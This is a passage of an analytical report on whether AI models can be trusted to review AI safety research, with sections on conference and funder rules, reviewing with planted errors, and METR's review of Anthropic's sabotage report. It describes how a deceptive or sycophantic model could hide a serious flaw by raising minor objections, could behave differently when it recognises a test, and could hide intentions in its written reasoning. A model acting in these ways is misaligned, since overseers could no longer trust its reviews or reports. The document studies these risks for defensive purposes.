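An outside model would help a good deal if it had no reason to give the same false verdict. Two deceptive models with unrelated aims would both have to benefit from approving the same flawed report, or find a way to cooperate. Whether models from competing developers would cooperate is conjecture. An honest outside model still has to find the flaw, so it helps less if it shares the first model's blind spots.

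### Training that rewards pleasing assessors

Developers train models partly on ratings from people and other models, which can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. A reviewer with this habit would flatter any company that asked for a review, even if the reviewer had no bias towards related models.

Good evidence shows that models adapt their answers to what users seem to prefer, but there is less evidence on how this affects reviews. Song describes an earlier pilot in which models that could see previous reviewers' conclusions confirmed them. The pilot was Song's own unreviewed work, and the newer paper doesn't rely on its conclusions. Anthropic found that during training, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about how to satisfy graders, but this doesn't show that the habit influenced a published review.

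It's also unclear which way a model's eagerness to please would bias its review. Anthropic asked its reviewers to look for missing concerns and said it preferred transparency, so a model eager to please would probably have offered some criticism. The most pleasing review might contain a few moderate reservations that the company could publish without embarrassment. The Claude reviews fit that description, but honest reviews of good reports would too.

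Using another developer's model as the reviewer would help little. Competitors also train their models to win approval, and the company whose research is being judged would still be requesting the review. It would help more if someone with no stake in the verdict requested it.

### Replies to the objection

Human reviewers have stakes too. An employee who checks a safety report may own shares in the company, and an academic may want its funding. Different people also make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification and many of the programs still failed in the same cases.

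This reply shows that independence is a matter of degree, but people and models still aren't equivalent. Kohli estimated that ten people's answers contained as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent answers, while the nine models' answers contained as much as 2.2 to 2.5. The human figure is approximate because it treats all the people as interchangeable. The strict version of the objection also doesn't apply to people, because the safety report isn't meant to establish whether a human reviewer is honest.

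AI companies already assess their own models. Outside testers contribute some results to Anthropic's system cards, but Anthropic does most of the testing and writes the report, so even a weak extra check, such as a model's review, could help. This argument holds as long as the model's review adds to other checks, but it fails if the developer cancels an outside review because a model has already done one, or if readers mistake the model for an independent reviewer.

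A model can also read far more of the record than a person can. Suppose that 5 of 100,000 internal messages mention a serious problem. Someone who reads 2,000 messages at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the five. A model that reads everything and has a 50% chance of recognising the problem in each message has a 97% chance of finding it at least once. However, the 97% figure holds only if the model's failures are independent. If it doesn't understand why this kind of problem is serious, it will miss all five.

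Even a model reviewing its own work can find errors it made while writing. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the reviewer can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on one claim at a time, look up evidence that the writer overlooked and follow checks written by people. Each of these gives it something it lacked when it made the error. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) provide some experimental support for the value of evidence. Three small models often accepted the same false claims, but after the researchers gave them trusted reference texts, no false claim was accepted by all three. That was a best case, since a reviewer of new safety research rarely has a text that contains the right answer.

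### Why a criticism usually counts for more than approval

The best reply to the circularity objection is that readers can check a criticism no matter who made it. When Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation of Opus 4.8 specifically tested for training-gaming, a reader could search the system card for one. An approval is harder to check, because the reader would have to repeat the review.

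Criticism from a reviewer in the same model family also goes against most of the reviewer's likely biases. Leniency, deceit and a tendency to please the developer would usually make it approve a flawed report, and a blind spot would make it miss the flaw. Its objections are therefore more credible, much as testimony against a friend is.

The table shows how this works for 1,000 imaginary safety reports. Of these, 100 have a serious flaw, so a report has a 10% chance of being flawed before any review.

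| Reviewer | Flawed reports it objects to | Sound reports it objects to | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 47% | 6.6% |
| Lenient | 20 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 69% | 8.2% |
| Fault-finding | 80 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 15% | 4.3% |

Readers learn much more from an ordinary reviewer's objections than from its approvals. The difference is greater if the reviewer is lenient, because a reviewer that rarely objects has usually found something serious when it does. A fault-finding reviewer is the exception, because it objects so often that its objections mean little and its approvals are more informative.

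Instructions can make a model raise more false objections. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave models a 471-word prompt to look for four kinds of error, 17–27% of the models' objections to unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 1–9% when the prompt simply asked for a referee report. Many of the additional false objections were about mathematics. With a much longer prompt that explained how to check for each kind of error, 3–6% of objections were clearly false. A developer that publishes a model's criticisms should therefore also publish the instructions the model was given.

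An objection counts for less if nobody outside the company can check it, or if the model merely repeated a staff discussion it had read. Minor objections can even mislead, because a deceptive model could criticise a few harmless omissions to make its silence about a dangerous one more convincing. A sycophantic model could do the same without any plan.

A model's criticism of a paper sometimes serves the model's interests. Suppose a paper reports that a new monitor catches Claude deceiving its users, and Claude's review calls the evidence weak. That verdict favours Claude, so it deserves the same suspicion as a positive review of a paper that calls Claude honest. Claude's approval of the monitor paper would count for more because it would go against Claude's interests. Even without any motive, models may undervalue work on their flaws, as they did when they gave lower scores to papers about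 limitations and risks. Readers should therefore consider which verdict would favour the model before weighing its review of research on its own family.

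## What rules have conferences, journals and funders adopted?

Leading AI conferences mostly let reviewers use language models for some purposes, while leading medical journals mostly forbid it. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules of 63 highly ranked AI conferences and 48 medical journals with high impact factors, and sorted them into four categories.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
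|---|---|---|
| No use of AI | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| Official AI-assisted reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Fichtl and colleagues link the difference to medicine's more developed publication ethics, especially the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, to which most medical journals subscribe. The medical journals that allow some use are mainly concerned with confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. The conferences that allow some use mostly allow help with language.

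The survey covers only prestigious venues, and it counts a small conference the same as one with 25,000 submissions. Its middle category also contains very different rules. Kim and colleagues use finer categories for the rules of computer science and general science venues. *Nature* and the human-computer interaction conference CHI allow help only with wording. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for several language-processing conferences, also permits tools that help check proofs. In 2026, ICLR and the language-modelling conference COLM did not prohibit any particular kind of help, but reviewers had to disclose any use and take responsibility for the result.

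### What reviewers may ask a model to do

For its 2026 conference, ICML published the most detailed list of permitted uses. Under its permissive policy, reviewers could give the paper to a model, ask about unclear passages or background concepts, use the model to look for related work, and have it polish a finished review. They could not ask it for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. ICML suggested that reviewers read the paper with the model's help, write a summary and judgment without it, and return to it only for polishing.

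The boundary between clarifying a paper and identifying its weaknesses is hard to keep in practice. A reviewer may ask a model why a proof needs a certain assumption, which counts as clarification. But the answer may be that the proof fails even with the assumption, which is a weakness the reviewer was not supposed to ask the model to find. ICML's list also left out some common uses, such as checking technical correctness, which two in five of the surveyed reviewers under this policy had used a model for.

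| Rule | What a reviewer may do with a model | Authors' choice |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, ban | Nothing, apart from inadvertent use in search engines or spelling checkers | Authors could insist on this policy |
| ICML 2026, permissive | Understand the paper, find related work, polish the review | Applied only if authors accepted it |
| ICLR 2027 | Get limited help with writing, with disclosure | None stated |
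| AAAI-26 | Improve the wording; the conference ran its own model | None |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Share submissions only with models the conference has approved | Authors could volunteer papers for an experiment |

### Consent and the matching of papers to reviewers

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers that ICML's organisers ran before writing the rules. Several of the 150 people who answered the first asked why it hadn't offered a complete ban as an option, so the organisers included one in the second. About 40% of respondents to the second survey said that, as reviewers, they strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would have insisted on a ban for reviews of their own papers.

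Only 74 people answered the second survey, so that last figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points even if the respondents were typical. When authors actually chose a policy, they insisted on a ban for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers and accepted either policy for the rest.

Reviewers also stated a preference. Of the 16,824 whom ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. The matching then followed a few rules:

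- Papers whose authors insisted on the ban went only to reviewers working under it.
- Other papers could go to reviewers under either policy.
- Each reviewer followed one policy for all assigned papers and could not see which policy a paper's authors had chosen.
- A reviewer whose own paper required the ban had to be willing to review without a model too.

The last rule ensured enough reviewers for the authors who wanted a ban. It also made the choice fairer, since authors could not impose a ban on others that they wouldn't follow themselves. Few reviewers had preferred the ban, but 63% worked under it because ICML assigned most of the flexible reviewers to it.

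Authors who insisted on the ban did not reliably get reviews written without a model. Kim and colleagues ran the Pangram detector on a sample of reviews and estimated that people had written 50.6% of the reviews of these papers without a model, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. Detector errors could explain some of the model use detected under the ban, but much of it is probably real, because so many reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model.

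AAAI-26 authors could not choose whether a model reviewed their papers, because every paper in full review received a review from the conference's official model. According to NeurIPS's description of its reviewing experiment, reviewers volunteer and use a model only on papers whose authors have also agreed.

### Confidentiality

A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot. ICML's permissive policy allowed this only with "privacy-compliant" tools, which don't train on users' data and limit how long they keep it. Business subscriptions, consumer subscriptions with training switched off, and models run on the reviewer's own computer all qualified. ICML called its definition an oversimplification, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't realistically enforce it.

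In the later survey, reviewers specified the type of access for 333 of the tools they named. Of these, 59.2% were standard versions and 16.2% were business or university versions. A standard version may or may not comply, depending on a setting that the conference cannot see.

Association for Computing Machinery conferences, including CHI, forbid reviewers to share any of a paper's content with a model. *Nature* forbids sharing it with "unsecured or public AI tools", which does not rule out secure ones.

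NeurIPS has moved in the same direction as *Nature*. In 2025, it told reviewers not to share submissions with "anyone or any LLMs". Its 2026 handbook forbids sharing them with "any unsanctioned LLMs". The new wording fits the reviewing experiment, in which volunteers use a model inside the conference's reviewing website. NeurIPS records all their prompts and the model's answers, with random codes in place of names. These records give the organisers more detail about reviewers' habits than a survey could, though some reviewers may ask fewer candid questions when they know they are being recorded.

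AAAI relied on its contract with the model's provider. Under AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the system retrieved a temporary copy of each anonymous paper, and the provider could not store or log it. The model didn't revise its review after the authors replied. Senior committee members had to remove harmful content, and authors could report serious problems to them privately.

### How conferences enforce the rules

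ICML enforced its ban with hidden phrases and rejected 497 papers as a result. It had no equivalent test for the permissive policy. Once a conference lets reviewers polish their reviews with a model, a model's style in a review no longer proves a violation. Under that policy, ICML therefore punished faults visible in the finished text, such as invented references, and treated a very poor review as a breach of the reviewer's duties whether or not a model had written it.

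ICLR took a similar approach in 2026. Responding to complaints about model-written reviews, it said detectors would only help area chairs decide which reviews to check. The organisers would punish reviewers for false claims, misrepresentations or invented references, and could reject the reviewers' own papers. Authors who received such a review could send the evidence to the area chairs in confidence.

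For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit part of a review to submit the assessment they originally wrote themselves, along with their exchanges with the model. Area chairs must do the same for their meta-reviews. ICLR treats a large mismatch between the original and the final review, or an "original" that a model wrote, as misrepresentation. It can reject all of an offender's papers or restrict future submissions. The policy also suggests that reviewers consider submitting their original text instead of using a model.

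The new rule addresses a weakness of detectors. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram can rarely tell whether a model expanded a person's notes into a review or wrote the review from scratch. Reviewers who supplied the judgment themselves can now show this by handing in their notes. However, dishonest reviewers can simply not disclose that they used a model, or they can have a model write the review and then produce rough notes to match. Faking notes takes little effort, and a detector would have trouble judging text that is short and untidy.

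NeurIPS mostly penalises late or negligent reviewing. Reviewers who are late can't see the reviews of their own papers until they finish, and neither can their co-authors. If a reviewer's work is grossly negligent and they don't fix it when told, NeurIPS may reject their papers. The organisers don't need to establish whether a model was involved, so they avoid falsely accusing reviewers of using one. But a fluent review written by a model and submitted on time could easily escape these penalties.

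Kim and colleagues asked ICML participants how their preferred rule would change if people didn't comply with it. Of the 723 people who answered, 43.6% explicitly said they would keep the same rule, 4.0% said they would change it, and the rest didn't make this clear. Among those who would change it, some wanted a complete ban because reviewers would stretch any permission, while others wanted broad permission because unenforceable limits burden only honest people. The survey gives the first group some support. Of the non-users who explained their decision, 61.7% cited the rules, so a ban evidently influences many people whom the conference could never catch.

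### What ICML learned from comparing its policies

ICML built two randomised comparisons into the matching. In the first, it randomly assigned the ban to 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy. Their acceptance rates and scores were almost the same as those of the papers that stayed under the permissive policy.

ICML randomly assigned 1,008 flexible reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews on 940 papers that had at least one review from each, so differences between papers could not affect the result. The average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote 199 more characters on average, roughly two or three lines.

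In the first comparison, area chairs rated the quality of reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, but adjusting for length removed about half of the difference. In the second, they rated the two groups' reviews the same. These results give little reason to think that limited permission improves reviews, although most reviewers who used a model believed it had improved theirs.

These figures measure the effect of a rule, which can be much smaller than the effect of using a model. If the policy influenced scores only by changing how many reviews involved a model, then

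effect of model involvement = effect of the policy / change in the share of reviews with model involvement

By Pangram's count, the permissive policy raised that share by 12.8 percentage points. Dividing the confidence interval by 0.128 gives a range from about −0.52 to 0.55, so model involvement might raise or lower a score by half a point without the experiment detecting it. By the survey's measure, the policy raised use by 69 percentage points, which narrows the range to about 0.1 in either direction. Both measures of use have obvious flaws, so it is unclear which range is closer to the truth.

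The near-zero result is still useful to a conference choosing between these two rules, because its reviewers would probably break them too. It suggests that scores and acceptance rates are a weak reason to prefer either rule. It provides much less evidence about fully model-written reviews, which both policies prohibited.

The survey also asked whether ICML should try official model-written reviews like AAAI's. Of 1,457 respondents, 22.2% wanted them for every paper, 31.7% wanted them only for authors who opted in, and 29.9% opposed them. Other venues are already trying versions of this. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is deploying a model to assess whether papers' claims are sound. EMNLP 2026 shows model-written reviews only to authors, and only after they have answered the human reviewers, so the model-written reviews can't influence that exchange.

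AAAI has kept AI-assisted review for its 2027 conference and limits each author to ten submissions. ICML announced its 2026 policies in December 2025, so it may soon announce those for 2027.

### The planned Alignment journal

AI safety researchers may soon have a journal with much looser rules on language models. The organisers of the planned Alignment journal intend to let authors and reviewers use models freely but hold both responsible for what they submit. They doubt that restrictions would work and would rather give reviewers better reasons to review carefully.

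One reason is that the journal expects to pay roughly $500–$2,000 per review. In one possible schedule, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 per page, and the editor doubles this for an excellent review. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600.

Payment could also attract people who do no work. Under the same schedule, someone who pasted that paper into a chatbot and submitted the output within a week would earn $800, unless the editor noticed. The scheme depends on editors recognising poor reviews, which should be easier at a small journal than at a conference with 90,000 reviews. The organisers list other risks, such as disputes over quality ratings and reviewers losing their altruistic motives, and are prepared to abandon payment if it backfires.

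Reputation would give reviewers another reason to be careful. For each accepted paper, a reviewer would earn an extra $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs on its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The journal would publish this beside the authors' abstract and would normally name the reviewers. Authors who couldn't accept the text could withdraw the paper. The organisers recognise that a careless rejection would do little harm to a reviewer's reputation, because reviewers of rejected papers would stay anonymous.

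Reviewer abstracts and payments to reviewers were both tried on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, at about $850 per paper. The abstracts caused very little conflict with authors. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies, possibly because the payments rewarded only the reports.

The journal's own use of models would be fairly limited at first. In a later post on automation, the organisers of Alignment journal describe a system that would point editors to errors they can check themselves, such as a mathematical mistake in a particular passage. If the system proved accurate, the journal might return flagged papers to their authors before an editor saw them, and authors could resubmit after considering the criticism. A model would also suggest reviewers, which carries little risk because an editor can ignore a bad suggestion.

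The organisers may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper for around $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reviews, as in AAAI's 2027 pilot. This prevents the report from influencing a reviewer's first opinion, but a reviewer who had consulted a chatbot would already have seen something similar.

### Funders' rules

Grant proposals are often more sensitive than conference papers. AI researchers commonly post their papers online around the time they submit them, whereas a rejected proposal may contain ideas that the applicant still hopes to pursue before anyone else does. Several public funders restricted reviewers' use of models early on:

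- **US National Institutes of Health (NIH):** In June 2023 it banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.
- **US National Science Foundation (NSF):** In December 2023 it banned reviewers from uploading proposals or review records to AI tools it had not approved.
- **UK Research and Innovation (UKRI):** In September 2024 it told assessors not to use generative AI in their assessments.
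- **European Research Council (ERC):** The European Commission, whose research programme funds the council, advised researchers in March 2024 to avoid substantial use of generative AI when evaluating proposals. This was general guidance for researchers, without the force of an ERC rule.

These are the original announcements, and any of these bodies may have revised its position since. Unlike the NIH's wording, the NSF's bans only unapproved tools, so the NSF can later approve one without reversing its policy, much as NeurIPS did when it added "unsanctioned" to its rule.

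### Tests of sorting proposals

A funder needs to know whether a model picks good proposals before using it officially. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test at a university programme that receives more than 70 short applications a year. Academics, practitioners and staff normally score them all and choose about 15 for expert review.

The programme built a system of several AI agents. Some of them analysed each proposal from an academic or a practical point of view and searched for related research and projects. A final agent then compared proposals two at a time, picked the stronger one and explained its choice. After more than a thousand of these comparisons, the system ranked the proposals with Elo ratings, a method from chess. Elo predicts that proposal A will beat proposal B with probability

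1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A proposal rated 1,600 is expected to beat one rated 1,500 in 64% of comparisons. The winner of each comparison gains more points if it was rated lower than its opponent. This produces a full ranking even if many pairs are never compared. Seventy proposals make 2,415 pairs, so a thousand comparisons would cover fewer than half of them.

The system assessed a year's applications in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The programme tested it on more than 200 applications from four earlier years. The system was about as good as the human reviewers at identifying the proposals that had eventually received money, though it would have shortlisted somewhat different ones.

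The benchmark favours the human reviewers, because a proposal they rejected could never receive funding, so matching them is a respectable result. But it shows little about most of the shortlist. If the programme funds 3 of 15 shortlisted proposals, any method that includes those 3 gets a perfect score, whatever it does with the other 12 places. Nobody can tell whether the AI's unusual choices were mistakes or good proposals that the reviewers missed, because those applicants never got to carry out their projects.

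Testing on old applications carries another risk because the agents searched for related work. A project funded three years ago may since have led to papers or news coverage. Unless the test excluded such material, the agents could have used it to identify the funded proposals.

A trial in the 2025–26 round avoided that problem because nobody yet knew the outcome. The programme assessed applications as usual, then showed the AI reports to its decision-makers before they finished the shortlist. The reports included points that human reviewers had missed and influenced some marginal cases. They also helped staff find suitable experts for the next stage. Stanford Impact Labs let applicants opt out and still has people review every proposal. It found early signs that the AI might change decisions more in certain fields or for certain methods, but couldn't tell whether this was bias or better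 judgment.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain piloted an algorithm that looked for immature biomedical proposals before peer review and suggested removing them from the competition. An error here could keep a proposal from the experts altogether, whereas a proposal misranked by Stanford's system still reaches a human reader. The safety of such a system depends mostly on the people who check its suggestions. The more carefully they read the flagged proposals, the more of its mistakes they will catch, but the less time it will save them on those proposals.

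None of the main AI safety funders appears to disclose whether it uses models to assess applications, so applicants can't currently tell whether a model will read their proposal or could reject it. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest, finds most of its grants through its own research, so it has less need for automated sorting. Smaller funders that run open rounds have more reason to use it. One of these, the new Lightcone Commons, aims to hold four rounds a year and make applications and evaluation less time-consuming.

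### Papers about the reviewing model

None of these rules addresses a model that reviews research about itself or a related model. Fichtl and colleagues recorded which uses venues permit, whether reviewers may upload papers and whether they must disclose AI use, but had no category for this kind of conflict of interest.

Conflict-of-interest rules for human reviewers don't cover the use of a model to review research about itself. NeurIPS hides a paper from any reviewer who has worked at the same organisation as one of its authors in the past three years, so an OpenAI employee can't review a colleague's paper. But the rule depends on who wrote the paper. If a university team with no such link to OpenAI reports deceptive behaviour in a GPT model, a reviewer could consult GPT about the paper, through an approved tool, without breaking the rule.

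The same problem arose in the official review process at AAAI-26, where an OpenAI model reviewed every paper, presumably including some about OpenAI's models. OpenAI also donated the computing credits. AAAI disclosed the sponsorship, but its overview of the system lists no exception for papers about OpenAI's models. The model's reviews contained no scores, which limited the possible damage.

Disclosure rules could at least reveal the conflict when a model helps review a paper about itself. Under ICLR's 2027 policy, the exchanges with a model that reviewers hand in may show which model they used. But ICLR doesn't show authors the reviewer's original text, and mentions only senior area chairs and programme chairs as people who may use it. Researchers who submit a paper about Claude might never learn that Claude helped write the review.

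The question will come up often at a journal devoted to alignment. If reviewers can use language models without restriction, one could ask Claude to assess a paper on Claude's honesty. The Alignment journal's organisers have also pointed to *Mirror*, a fully automated journal of AI interpretability in which language models carry out and write up all the research, which is also about language models.

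## Which safeguards would make a model's review worth relying on?

Conference and funder rules mostly cover who may use a model and for what, so a reviewer can follow all of them and still submit a model's mistakes. Each safeguard in the table addresses a specific way a model's review can mislead people.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing model use | Area chairs mistake reviews that relied on one model for independent opinions | Indirect, and it depends on honesty | A minute or two per review |
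| Hiding authors' and models' names | Favouritism based on names | Good for names, poor for a familiar style | Almost nothing |
| Using models from several developers | Blind spots and leniency towards relatives | Good for planted errors | Time to check more objections |
| Having a person decide and record the reasons | People adopt a verdict without checking it | Little direct evidence | Perhaps half an hour per paper |
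| Publishing the prompt and full output | Leading instructions and selective reporting | Some | Confidentiality, and authors can tailor papers to the prompt |
| Reviewing a sample of papers without models | Models change decisions and nobody notices | ICML's trial was feasible, but many reviewers broke the ban | Scarce reviewers |
| Planting errors | Nobody knows what the model misses | Good for the kinds of error planted | Some weeks of work before each conference |

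### Disclosure and hidden names

Disclosing which model a reviewer used is useful mainly because it lets area chairs see when reviewers who agree have consulted the same one. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* mentions a proposal that reviewers also disclose the model's version, their prompts and the date. The date matters because providers update some models without renaming them, as Litvak points out.

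Disclosure can't catch a reviewer who lies, and the ICML reviewers who broke the ban on using models could hardly have admitted it at the time. Reviewers would probably be more honest about using models if disclosing it carried no penalty.

Hiding names prevents a model from favouring a famous university, unless it recognises the paper, but it doesn't prevent self-preference, where a model favours its own writing. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and it still favoured its own when they hid who had written which. Reminding it about self-preference corrected none of the votes in which it had picked its own summary although a panel of other models preferred GPT-3.5's. Altering its internal activity corrected up to 97% of them, but the versions that achieved this also reversed 47–93% of the votes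 in which it had rightly preferred its own summary. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, so newer models may respond better to a reminder, but a conference shouldn't assume they do.

For a safety paper, the organisers can also replace the name of the model under study with "Model A" in the copy given to the reviewing model. They could also run the review twice, once with the real name and once with a competitor's, and distrust the verdict if it changes more than it does between identical runs. Neither safeguard catches errors that the reviewing model would make regardless of the name.

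### More models, and a person who decides

Using models from several developers can catch errors that a single system misses. In Litvak's test, all the Claude, GPT and Gemini versions together found 91 of the 100 planted errors, 20 more than the best single system.

One review each from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $0.73 per paper in total, but together the three models produced about 94 comments per paper. At two minutes per comment, a person would need more than three hours to check them all, or somewhat less after merging duplicates. If a conference adds models without limiting the number of comments, the main burden is the time its reviewers spend checking them.

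Area chairs then have to decide which comments matter. If they must record their reasons, they have to name the evidence that convinced them, which is harder to do after only skimming a model's verdict. No one seems to have directly tested whether this improves decisions. Area chairs could also get around the requirement by having a model write the reasons.

The order of work probably matters more. People should write down their own assessment before they see the model's, as AAAI plans for 2027. Organisers can then compare the two versions to see what the model changed.

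### Publishing the prompt and the full output

*ProReviewer* reports that its system sometimes identified a planted error in its working log but left it out of the review. An area chair with access to the log could recover the error. Prompts can also help, as adding a single sentence that told Alharbi's models to cross-check claims nearly doubled the share of errors they found.

Conferences can't publish a model reviewer's prompt and output immediately, because the output may reveal an unpublished paper's contents and authors who know the prompt can tailor their papers to it. A reasonable compromise is to give authors and area chairs the full output during review and publish the prompt after the decisions.

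### Keeping some papers free of models

A conference that uses models for every paper has no comparison group. It could review a random sample of papers without models, but a small sample would reveal only large effects. The organisers would need about 3,500 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 27% to 30%.

A smaller sample is more useful for estimating how many real flaws go undetected. Suppose human reviewers find 20 serious flaws in the sampled papers, and a model reviewing the same papers separately finds 30, including 12 that the people also found. The model found 12 of the people's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. People and the model found 38 different flaws between them, so both missed about 12. The number missed is higher if they tend to overlook the same flaws.

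This works only if the human reviewers don't use models. Pangram detected some model involvement in about half of the sampled ICML reviews written under the ban, so organisers would probably need volunteers or paid reviewers.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

To test whether a model can review papers about deception by AI systems, conference organisers could first collect papers that experts consider sound. The papers should be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't have memorised the correct versions. Zubeldia and colleagues used preprints from two days that fell after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

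The organisers then introduce the kinds of flaw that a reviewer ought to catch. They might change the description of the data so that test questions also appear in the training set, delete a sentence about failed attempts, or extend a conclusion from one model to all models. A model can propose the changes, but preferably not the one under test. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 for this. After it filtered out invalid and easy errors, 39% of Gemini's proposals and 7% of GPT-5's remained. People should also confirm that each flaw is serious and that a careful reader could find it.

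Zubeldia and colleagues made four versions of each paper. They added up to four errors to each of three versions, because a copy with too many flaws no longer resembles a real paper. They left the fourth unaltered to show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

The model reviews every copy with the same prompt it will use on real submissions. The organisers count a flaw as found only if the review identifies both the right passage and the right problem. Models can do much of this matching. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different developers as judges, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases.

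Suppose the reviewer finds all 60 of 60 planted flaws. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If it missed a share *p* of such flaws, its chance of finding all 60 would be (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a reviewer finds all 60 flaws, the upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by 60, or 5%. To lower the bound to 1%, the reviewer would have to find every flaw in a set of about 300. If it missed 3 of 60, its measured miss rate would be 5%, but the upper bound would be about 12%.

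The formula also assumes that the flaws are independent. Sixty flaws in 60 papers provide more information than 60 spread evenly across five, because a reviewer could miss several flaws in one unusually difficult paper. No general reviewing system in the published tests comes close to a perfect score.

### Why real flaws may be harder to find

The 5% bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Litvak planted equal numbers of errors in each paper and spread them across categories, but nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If a reviewer misses 5% of contradictions and every omission, and a fifth of real flaws are omissions and the rest are contradictions, it misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24% of all flaws.

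A planted error is an edit to a finished paper, so other passages often contradict it. Alharbi left such contradictions in place so that the errors would be detectable. An author who misunderstands a method may repeat the mistake throughout the paper, which leaves no contradiction to find.

A model may also notice that it's taking a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' scores are equivalent to picking out the test transcript 76–89% of the time from a random pair containing one of each kind. The newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors. The experiment didn't include paper reviews, and models may detect tests less often when they aren't asked to.

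Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

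Planting errors in papers can reveal which kinds of flaw a model doesn't understand, because it will miss them whether or not it suspects a test. This is a poor check for deliberate deception, since a model could report the planted errors and conceal a real flaw when that served its goals. Mixing altered papers with ordinary submissions makes the test harder to recognise, but a capable model might still notice.

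### Outsiders with access to internal records

A conference-style review isn't enough for a company's safety report, because much of the evidence is private. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to some private evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Its review differed in several ways from the reviews Claude models later wrote of Anthropic's system cards.

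| | Claude's reviews of system cards | METR's review of the pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the draft match the internal discussions? | Does the evidence support the conclusions? |
| Access | Many internal Slack channels | The unredacted report, other internal documents and answers from staff |
| Relationship to Anthropic | Anthropic trained the reviewer | Separate organisation, bound by a confidentiality agreement |

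According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the process took about ten weeks. METR also saw an unredacted draft of the internal team's review, sample data from alignment assessments, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous autonomous abilities. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had seen no sign of the model deliberately doing badly on tests.

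Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewing model that only compared the draft with the company's existing beliefs could easily have approved the original statement.

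METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but its final review listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones. It argued that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without writing them down, and that the model's ability to recognise tests might have distorted the alignment assessment more than Anthropic claimed. It also found that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. An earlier draft had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication.

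Anthropic controlled the redactions. METR could read the redacted text and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified, but could not reveal the text. METR found the redactions reasonable on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some of the redacted information about how Opus 4 compared with other models. Anthropic also checked METR's review before publication, under the confidentiality agreement, and made no changes.

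METR still had to accept much of what Anthropic told it without verification. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. The stakes were also low, since Anthropic's safety policy didn't depend on the pilot report. A company might be less cooperative if a bad review could delay a release.

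For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted and received answers to more than two dozen questions. When it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published its original and updated assessments, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after METR objected.

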